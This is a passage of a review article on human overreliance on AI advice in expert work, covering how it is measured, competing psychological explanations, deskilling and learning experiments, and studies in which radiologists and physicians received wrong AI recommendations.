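# Overreliance on AI advice in expert work: how it biases judgement and how interfaces can deter it

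## What overreliance is and how experiments measure it

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's answer when that answer is wrong. Researchers study it in settings where a system gives a recommendation on a case, such as a diagnosis, a fingerprint match or a credit rating, and a person makes the final decision. That person may be a practitioner, meaning someone trained to judge such cases (a radiologist, a forensic examiner, a data analyst), but in most experiments is a lay volunteer working online. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, a review of about 60 papers for Microsoft, observe that calls for human oversight make users the last line of defence against AI failures. Overreliance undermines this oversight because users accept the errors they are supposed to catch.

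In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) define reliance as behaviour, the observable act of following advice, and distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. A client may distrust a bank adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular tip.

### One case and several ways to go wrong

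A radiologist is reading a mammogram that contains a small cancer. On her own, she would rate it 4 on a five-point scale of suspicion and order a biopsy, but the AI's rating on her screen is 2, benign. If she enters a 2, she has over-relied, because she has replaced her correct judgement with a wrong recommendation. If she would have missed the cancer anyway, many studies would still record overreliance because she accepted a wrong recommendation, even though the AI did not cause the miss. Much of the difficulty in measuring overreliance comes from telling these two cases apart.

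If the ratings are swapped, so that the AI correctly shows 4 but she thinks 2 and keeps her 2, she is underrelying on the AI. Underreliance means rejecting a correct recommendation in favour of one's own wrong judgement. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace the distinction between overreliance and underreliance to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse of automation, respectively.

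Automation bias can lead to this error when the radiologist sees the AI's 2 and searches the image less closely than she otherwise would. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) adopts a definition in which people use the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the system marks nothing and she fails to notice the mass. In an error of commission, the system marks healthy tissue and she orders a needless biopsy. The two are harder to tell apart when a system rates every image, because a radiologist who enters the AI's 2 both follows a wrong recommendation and misses a cancer.

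Lyell and colleagues measured both kinds in 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degree. Each student prescribed medicines for nine fictional patients in a simulated hospital system, and each patient's list contained one dangerous prescription. The system correctly flagged the dangerous item in some scenarios, gave no alerts in others, and in the rest failed to flag the dangerous item and raised a false alert about a safe medicine. The researchers warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. Students missed the dangerous item in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with incorrect ones. They withheld a safe medicine in 7.4% of scenarios without alerts and 64.3% of those with a false alert.

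The students missed nearly half of the dangerous items even in the scenarios without alerts, so the failed alerts account for only about 29 percentage points of the 77.8%.

Anchoring pulls a person's own judgement towards the AI's answer. The radiologist examines the image carefully, but she starts from the AI's score of 2, adjusts too little and enters a 3. Her patient goes home without a biopsy, but a count of accepted recommendations will miss the AI's influence because she didn't enter a 2.

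Bias transfer can be seen only after the AI is removed. If the system consistently under-rates a certain kind of mass, and a radiologist keeps under-rating it after the hospital switches the system off, she has adopted the system's error. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overdependence" for a different problem, a long-run habit of letting the system replace one's own judgement and learning. A radiologist could become overdependent even on a system that was always right.

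### Two experimental layouts

To conclude that an AI recommendation displaced a correct judgement, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it. The two standard experimental designs handle this differently.

In the first, which researchers call concurrent, the case and the recommendation appear together and the person gives one answer. In the second, the sequential layout, the person answers first. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) sets out a typical trial: participants read a profile of someone, make a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rate their confidence, then see the AI's prediction with an explanation, and finally predict and rate their confidence again. The design comes from older research on human advisers, where it goes by the name judge-advisor system. It now dominates. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed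 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them had people answer before seeing the advice. (Twenty of the 22 also used lay people or crowd workers, which limits what the measured rates can say about practitioners.)

The sequential layout records, case by case, whether the person was right before seeing the advice and whether the advice changed their answer. But asking for an answer first also changes the behaviour being studied. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions involve no separate human judgement before the AI's output arrives, and that people may anchor on their own first answer. Having to commit to an answer is also a form of cognitive forcing, which designers use to deter overreliance. And because the person has already searched the case when the recommendation appears, this layout can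 hardly detect automation bias in the search itself. A rate measured this way probably understates overreliance when the AI's answer is on the screen from the start.

The concurrent layout is closer to such workplaces, but it leaves no record of the unaided judgement. If the radiologist enters the AI's wrong 2, nobody can tell whether she changed her mind or never saw the mass. A comparison group or condition without AI, like the one Lyell and colleagues used, shows how many extra errors the advice caused overall, but not which ones.

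*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two layouts in an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and judged whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image (the concurrent group), and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers (the sequential group). The AI gave every finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside those scoring 60% or more. Findings just above and just below 60% differ little except for the triangle, so a jump in reporting at that threshold suggests that the AI influenced the radiologists, even when there is no first answer to compare against. The chance that a radiologist reported a finding jumped there by 24 percentage points in the concurrent group and by 11 in the sequential group. The sequential group rarely revised an answer after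 seeing the triangles, so some of its 11-point jump probably comes from the images themselves. The difference between the groups is therefore a better measure of anchoring, though a rough one with only 19 participants.

### Counting overreliance

The simplest measure divides the wrong recommendations that people followed by the wrong recommendations they saw:

overreliance rate = wrong recommendations followed ÷ wrong recommendations shown

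It works in either layout and needs no first answer, but it does need an agreed right answer, which expert work does not always have. Fogliato and colleagues had to use a vote among 10 to 13 radiologists whose agreement with one another was weak. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the problem is greater with language models, because an output can be partly right or a matter of opinion.

The rate also combines the two situations from the mammogram example, a correct judgement that the AI's advice made wrong and an error the person would have made anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore exclude cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's. They then measure how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and their own is wrong, and how often they keep their own answer when it is right and the AI's is wrong.

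relative AI reliance = own errors corrected by right advice ÷ own errors that met right advice

relative self-reliance = own right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ own right answers that met wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. Overreliance in the strict sense is 1 minus relative self-reliance.

In a hypothetical example, a person judges 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and sticks with any answer the AI confirms.

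| Who is right before the advice | Cases | What the person does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | keeps the shared answer | 56 |
| Only the AI | 24 | adopts the AI's answer in 18 | 18 |
| Only the person | 14 | keeps own answer in 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 6 | keeps the shared wrong answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 80 |

Relative AI reliance is 18 ÷ 24, or 0.75. Relative self-reliance is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43. The person alone would have got 56 + 14 = 70 cases right. With the AI, the person gets 80 right, because the advice corrects 18 wrong judgements but also leads the person to abandon 8 correct ones.

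Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only when the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone. This team fails that test because it only ties with the AI, which gets 56 + 24 = 80 alone. Choosing the right answer in all 38 disagreements would have given the team 94.

The overreliance rate in this example also depends heavily on the denominator. The AI was wrong in 20 cases and the person ended up with its wrong answer in 14 of them, so the simple rate is 70%. Counting only those of the 20 cases where the person was right at first gives 8 of 14, or 57%. Raees and Papangelis give a third version in their appendix, which divides the same 8 cases by all 38 initial disagreements, or 21%. All three rates describe the same behaviour, so a reader comparing percentages from different papers has to check which one each paper used.

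Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to scoring reliance by whether each recommendation turned out to be right. The AI is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements, so if nothing in a case reveals which side is right, the best policy is to follow the AI every time. Someone who did so would have an overreliance rate of 100%, even though their decisions were reasonable.

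They propose to define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two disagree, and then to split the lost score into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The other, discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. The person in the example followed the AI in 26 of 38 disagreements. Suppose the evidence in each case was enough for an ideal judge to see who was right. That judge would follow the AI 24 times and score 94. Made to follow it 26 times, the ideal judge would still score 92. So of the 14 points separating the real person from the ideal, 2 come from following the AI too often and 12 from following it in the wrong places. (Signal detection theory makes a related split, between how well people tell cases apart and how readily they say yes.)

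Real data can show much the same pattern. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which online participants answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had blamed overreliance for the failure of explanations to help. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. Help in spotting the AI's errors would address that problem, but a general warning to trust it less would do little good.

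### Why accuracy, agreement and trust ratings mislead

Many experiments report none of these measures and infer overreliance from something easier to collect, most often final accuracy. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 16 report it, often beside other measures. In the 100 cases, a person who copied the AI every time would also score 80, despite giving up all 14 of the judgements that only they had right, while the other person gave up 8. Schoeffer and colleagues point out more generally that a new interface feature can raise accuracy simply by getting people to follow a good AI more often, without making them better at catching its mistakes.

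Composite scores have the same weakness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised an overall score of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But the explanations did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

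The rate of agreement with the AI doesn't isolate overreliance, because it includes cases in which the person reached the same answer independently. In the worked example, the person's final answer matches the AI's in 88 cases, but 62 of those answers already matched before the advice appeared. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists who answered first ended up agreeing with the AI on 89% of findings, against 91% in the concurrent group. These similar rates do not show that the AI swayed both groups about equally, since the first group changed only 70 of its 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output. The rate at which people follow the AI also doesn't show whether they followed it when it was right or when it was wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI is right two times in three and a person follows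 it two times in three, final accuracy can fall anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

Trust ratings are the weakest guide of the three because they record an attitude towards the system as a whole. Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, risk or self-confidence is involved. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), answers to a questionnaire on trust and willingness to rely explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI's advice. Ratings can also change while behaviour stays the same. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it carried an AI label, but were just as accurate and relied on it just as much.

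The reverse happened in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, where 199 lay participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw the words that most influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 30% in the first group and 39% in the second, a borderline statistically significant difference. Relative self-reliance hardly differed, at 72% and 69%. Average trust in the AI was 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

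## Why people think less once an answer is on the screen

Trust ratings explain little about why someone accepts a particular wrong answer, so much of the research focuses on cognitive engagement, the effort a person puts into examining the evidence and the recommendation in a given case. A radiologist who sees the AI's score first can still study the image as closely as she would have alone, but people often don't make that effort. Researchers have four main explanations for this, and they disagree about what would restore the effort.

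### Four explanations

Dual-process theory, which grew out of work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, divides thinking into a fast, intuitive mode and a slow, analytical one. On this account, people who receive AI advice form a general rule, such as "this system is good at spotting masses", and then follow it without examining each case, because following the rule takes almost no effort. If this is right, overreliance should persist even where checking would be worth the effort, until something interrupts the routine. Cognitive forcing is meant to interrupt it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) warns against reading too much into the theory. Gaps in knowledge, which slowing down does not fill, contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and attempts to train doctors out of their biases have had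 inconsistent results.

The cost-benefit account starts from the price of checking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a case against what they stand to gain, often without being aware of it. Put as a formula, checking pays when

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that a check reveals it × cost of the error > effort of checking

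If people weigh the effort of checking AI advice against the benefit, they should check more when errors are serious or checking is easy, even if nobody forces them to. This could also be why explanations so often fail to help. If an AI estimates the calories in a photo of a meal and lists the ingredients, adding up the list takes about as much work as estimating the calories directly. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, analysed online discussions among designers of apps and websites, one of whom complained that verifying the AI's output cancelled out the time it saved.

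Complacency is one of the oldest explanations. It comes from research on people who monitor automatic systems, work closely associated with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. After a long run of correct outputs, operators stop watching closely. Shukla and colleagues retell the case of a flight crew who had repeatedly relied on automated settings and did not notice that their plane was 70 miles off course. The problem should get worse as systems improve, because people are less prepared for failures when they are rarer.

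Researchers need a standard for how much watching is enough before they can call this a mistake. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues describe one from signal processing in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*. The Nyquist–Shannon theorem gives how often a changing signal must be sampled to reconstruct it. By this standard, an operator who looks less often than that is complacent, but one who looks often enough can still miss a failure without being complacent.

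Mikhaylova and colleagues themselves favour a different explanation, base-rate neglect. A base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the evidence in a particular case. Bayes' rule combines it with the AI's output:

probability of cancer given a flag = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose 10 of 1,000 women have cancer. The AI flags 9 of them, a recall of 90%, and 99 of the 990 healthy women, a false-positive rate of 10%. Only 9 of the 108 flagged women, about 8%, have cancer. Someone who forgets how rare cancer is may mistake the 90% recall for the chance that a flag is right, and accept far too many flags.

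Base-rate neglect explains false alarms better than missed cancers. When a condition is rare, the base rate supports a "benign" verdict, so someone who ignores the base rate should doubt that verdict too much. The radiologist who replaces her correct 4 with the AI's 2 is making some other mistake. Mikhaylova and colleagues could reply that the starting probability includes everything a practitioner has observed before seeing the AI's output, but neglecting it in that broad sense is hard to tell apart from automation bias. They propose the idea without testing it in an experiment. Its main advantage is that researchers can use it to judge someone's reasoning even when nobody knows the right answer.

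| Account | Overreliance should be high when | It should fall when |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-process | people follow a general rule about the AI | something makes them analyse the case |
| Cost-benefit | checking is laborious and errors cost them little | checks get easier or stakes rise |
| Complacency | the system has worked well for a long time | people see it fail |
| Base-rate neglect | the AI flags something rare | people estimate how common it is |

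The dual-process and cost-benefit accounts conflict most clearly over incentives. If people follow the AI out of habit, paying them more for correct answers should change their behaviour little, whereas it should change it a lot if they are weighing effort against reward. Complacency is harder to separate from the cost-benefit account, because a system that rarely fails gives people less reason to check it. Checking such a system less often can be reasonable given its record, but it becomes complacency when the operator checks less than the remaining risk justifies.

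### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the cost-benefit account in five studies with 731 online participants in the United States. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze's starting point led to, and a simulated AI suggested an answer. In most of the studies the AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilots. Participants first practised with feedback, so they could see the AI make mistakes. The researchers then measured the simple overreliance rate.

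The researchers used mazes so they could control how much effort it took to check the AI's answer. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares, and the larger ones took more work to solve. Some participants saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, its route ran through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the error.

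The first study compared these conditions with 340 people. Among those who saw only the suggestion, overreliance was higher in medium mazes than in small ones. The highlighted route made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones, where following a line is much easier than finding a way out. This is roughly what the account predicts, although the researchers had also expected a reduction in the medium mazes.

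They then made the explanation harder to use. Another 170 people got the route as a written list of steps ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace on the maze. In medium and large mazes, they over-relied more than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as much as people who got no explanation. The easiest explanation to use was a route that turned blue once it had crossed a wall. Fifteen people got this version on large mazes, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion.

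In the fourth study, 114 people worked on large mazes, earning one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Overreliance was lower at the higher rate. If an AI is wrong one time in five, catching all its errors earns an average of 10 extra cents a maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. Even so, the fifty-fold rise in pay had a smaller estimated effect than the highlighted route.

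In the last study, 76 people could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving one that also came with an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower payment to find the point where each person had no preference between the two. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. They most valued the explanations that saved them the most work.

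The effect of the bonus is hard to reconcile with a strict dual-process account, in which people follow the AI automatically. It could fit a looser version, in which a larger reward is another thing that makes people stop and think. Vasconcelos and colleagues reinterpret cognitive forcing as a way of making reliance take more effort. Each theory can therefore explain the other's main result, which makes them less distinct than they first look.

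There is also a problem with what the studies measured. They used the concurrent layout, so nobody knows what participants would have chosen alone. A person who accepts a wrong exit in a 50-by-50 maze may have skipped the check to save effort. But she may also have tried to solve the maze, got lost and fallen back on the AI. The blue line raises a similar doubt, because it may have worked by making the error impossible to miss, and people don't need to weigh costs and benefits to notice it. (The samples overlap as well. The same 85 people who saw highlighted routes in large mazes appear in the first three studies.)

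The researchers also measured need for cognition, a stable trait describing how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They expected the benefit of explanations in large mazes to depend on this trait, but found no such pattern. In an unplanned analysis of the medium mazes, explanations made less difference to people who scored high on the trait.

Practitioners rarely get explanations that expose errors as clearly as those in the maze study, where a wrong suggestion always came with a visibly impossible route. A highlighted region on a mammogram shows where the AI found something suspicious, but a radiologist can study it without learning whether the AI is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues do not claim that their findings extend to high-stakes work or to decisions without a clear right answer. Being able to check the advice may not be enough to prevent overreliance either, as Lyell and colleagues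 found with medical students who had a drug reference available.

These studies largely do not test complacency or base-rate neglect. A 20-minute session with an AI that is wrong one time in five is a poor substitute for years with a system that rarely fails. Participants over-relied on the AI in a task that gave them no reason to expect one exit more than another, so overreliance can occur without base-rate neglect in the narrow sense.

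### What workers report about their own effort

In 2025 Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers about their use of generative AI. According to Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza's summary in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, workers with more confidence in the AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking and doing less checking of their own. Complacency could explain this pattern, but so could a sensible decision about where to spend effort, since someone who believes the AI is usually right expects to gain less from checking.

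Reports like these cannot settle whether people are thinking too little. A worker who says a task took less thought may have skipped a necessary check, or may have correctly judged that none was needed. Confidence in the AI may lead people to think less, but the correlation could also arise because some tasks are easy, which gives people good reason to trust the AI and little need to think hard. People may also misjudge their own effort, particularly if a fluent answer makes the work feel easy. Without a count of errors in the finished work, nobody can tell whether the reduced effort did any harm.

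Behavioural records avoid some of these problems. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 117 people wrote essays, some with help from ChatGPT. ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to what people learned, and activity logs showed that those who used it monitored their own work less.

### From less effort to less skill

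The essay experiment suggests that relying on AI may do harm that outlasts the task. People who save effort on a case may also miss out on practice. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a novice leaves the work to the AI and never gets good at it. Both differ from bias transfer, because people may do worse without copying any of the AI's errors.

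The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out this problem for oversight decades ago. Operators have to take over when automation fails, but automation may have eroded the skills they need to do so. For AI, the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues reviewed past procedures at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help doctors detect growths. It measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The study compared procedures done without AI assistance in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

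According to Sánchez's account of the study, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later procedures. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

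The AI may not have caused the fall. The study compared procedures before and after without randomisation, so the patients, the season or something else about how the centres worked may have changed. Each endoscopist contributed only about 34 of the later procedures on average. Even if the AI was responsible, three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. The endoscopists may instead have come to expect a prompt and searched less carefully without one, which would look the same in these figures as lost ability.

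Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured clinicians' unassisted skill after they had used AI. The claim that AI deskills doctors therefore rests on one observational comparison. That is enough evidence to justify monitoring, but not to estimate how large or lasting the loss is.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Evidence on learning is stronger, because researchers can decide at random who gets help. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this with 52 programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Shen did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the full solution, while the others had only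 the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). The paper reports this as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which suggests that these programmers may be worse at catching an AI's mistakes. The AI group was not significantly faster either.

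Shen and Tamkin attribute much of the difference to errors. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors while coding and had to work out how to fix them, while the typical participant with AI ran into one. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it, so thinking about the code seems to have mattered more than typing it.

By watching screen recordings, the researchers sorted the AI users into six ways of working:

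| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

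The contrast is striking, but the groups are tiny and participants chose how they worked. Those who asked conceptual questions may have been stronger or more curious programmers to begin with.

The comparison between the two main groups is more reliable. The groups weren't perfectly matched, as six people in the control group and three in the AI group had full marks on a short test of related knowledge beforehand. But the result held after the researchers adjusted for speed on a warm-up task. Four of the 26 people without AI never finished the second task, which if anything should have lowered their scores. In two earlier pilots, a quarter to a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI secretly used it, which spoiled the results, so the researchers switched to a platform where they could check screen recordings.

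The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants earned a flat $150 and had no need to use Trio again. An engineer who has to maintain the code next month might put more effort into learning it. The participants were beginners with Trio, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, according to the paper's table. The Next Web and Anthropic both describe them as mostly junior. Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?*, a blog post written two days after the paper's release, questions the popular reading that the paper proves AI makes people slower and dumber, and the results don't show that it makes them slower.

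### What later experiments add

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It asked 54 computer science students to build a small game as a website. One group had a coding agent, an AI that edits the user's code directly. The other had a chatbot limited to short, generic snippets, so its users had to write most of the code themselves. The agent's users produced more accurate websites but did much worse on questions about their own code.

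All the students then had to extend their websites using only the chatbot. Those who had worked with the agent did slightly better, but they had started from more complete websites. Once the researchers adjusted for that head start, they did worse. With the agent, weaker students also produced first versions about as accurate as those of stronger students but understood them less well, which a teacher or manager looking only at the finished website would have missed.

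This supports Shen and Tamkin's concern without repeating their test. Balepur and colleagues compared two kinds of AI help and measured whether people understood code they had just submitted. Code is easier to understand for someone who wrote it. They did not test whether people had learned a skill they could use elsewhere.

Larger experiments suggest a smaller effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems with or without an AI that already had the answers, then three more without it. People who had used the AI solved 57% of the final three problems, compared with 74% in the control group.

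Part of that gap came from how the researchers chose whom to analyse. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could easily meet that threshold with an AI's help. A second trial screened everyone with a pretest before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%). People who had used the AI also skipped more problems. The researchers interpreted this as giving up, but in the second trial the difference could have been due to chance.

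Within the AI group of the second trial, people who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. Both groups of AI users had scored similarly on the pretest, but they chose how to use the AI, so differences in motivation could explain some of the gap. The control group had just solved 11 problems for themselves, so a lack of practice may explain the rest, without any damage to people's abilities.

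There is little evidence that using AI throughout a course harms learning on average. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming students, most of which compared exam results after several weeks of teaching with or without AI. Where students could not use AI in the exam, those who had learned with it scored 0.06 standard deviations lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Where they could use it, they scored 0.76 standard deviations higher. The meta-analysis does not include Shen and Tamkin's paper, which came out after its search ended in December 2025, and six of the ten studies did not assign students at random.

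An average effect near zero can combine gains for some learners with losses for others. Fan reports an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised the unaided test scores of 211 participants by 0.27 standard deviations, the opposite of Shen and Tamkin's result. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts.

The best evidence that the form of help matters comes from a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised students' scores on practice problems by 48%, but those students then scored 17% lower than students without AI on an exam they took unaided. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores even more, with no detectable loss in the exam. The researchers decided who got answers and who got hints, so the students' own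 curiosity or ability cannot explain the difference. Almost all of this research concerns students, online volunteers and people learning something new, so it is unknown whether the same holds for qualified radiologists or forensic examiners.

### When less effort is a mistake

Thinking less about a case is often the right choice. In a study by Liu and colleagues, asking the AI for the answer was sensible because it always had the solution, and participants were told that wrong answers carried no penalty and that pay did not depend on the score. The drawback appeared only when the researchers took the AI away without warning.

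Whole services can also save effort without visible harm. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

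A practitioner fails to engage when she accepts a recommendation without checking it, even though a mistake would be serious and a check would be practical and likely to reveal it. An overreliance rate cannot identify such cases, because it can be high even when reliance is sensible. Researchers can learn more by changing the stakes. If people catch more errors when a correct answer is worth 50 cents instead of one cent, they could have caught at least some of the errors they missed at the lower rate. If they catch no more, they may lack the skill to see the errors, or the check may be too hard, and then urging them to pay attention will achieve little.

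People who accurately weigh the effort of checking against the harm of an error can still check too little, because the harm doesn't always fall on them. For example, checking a scan again takes a radiologist an extra minute, but a missed cancer harms the patient. Trainees face a similar problem over time. Handing a routine case to the AI saves them effort today, but the lost practice may matter only years later, when they have to recognise a mistake by the system. To account for this, the cost-benefit formula has to include the value of practice as well as the chance of catching an error in the case at hand.

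## How wrong recommendations change the judgements of trained professionals

Training should make an AI's advice easier to check. A radiologist, for example, can rate a mammogram without help. On the cost-benefit account, practitioners should therefore catch many errors that lay volunteers would miss. Researchers often test this by writing some wrong recommendations, presenting them as the AI's output and counting how many the practitioners accept. Most such experiments with practitioners come from medicine.

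### Wrong scores on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that doctors use to classify breast findings and decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

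| Experience | Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, inexperienced radiologists rated only two or three of the 12 misleading cases correctly, and very experienced ones five or six. The group sizes come from the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

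The gap of 60 percentage points in the first row probably includes both the harm done by wrong advice and the benefit of right advice. The experiment had no condition without AI, so its results can't separate the two. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, wrong advice would account for 40 points of the gap and right advice for the other 20. Reading times also fell as the session went on, which may mean that the radiologists were checking less or just that they had got used to the software.

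AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment by Taib and colleagues. Ten British breast-screening readers read 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The AI missed 14 of the cancers. It made these errors itself, although the researchers had deliberately assembled a test set with many of its errors. The median reader caught 71% of those 14 cancers when working alone but only 39% with the AI.

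Eye tracking showed that readers looked at fewer points in these images when they had the AI, and for slightly less time at each. The changes were small (0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47) but consistent with automation bias.

The AI's false alarms did not have the same harmful effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, compared with 21% without the AI. On one normal mammogram, the AI marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked an area on it before seeing the AI's output, and only two did so afterwards. Low scores like these may have reassured them. Readers may also have required stronger evidence before calling any woman back, which would explain why they missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms.

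Practitioners also follow bad advice when they believe it comes from a person. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent in both cases.

### Wrong diagnoses from a chatbot

Radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment could not avoid seeing the AI's suggestion, but physicians who use a chatbot can choose whether to consult it and can learn about its weaknesses beforehand. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026) tested whether this choice and training protect physicians from wrong advice. The trial ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025.

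All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

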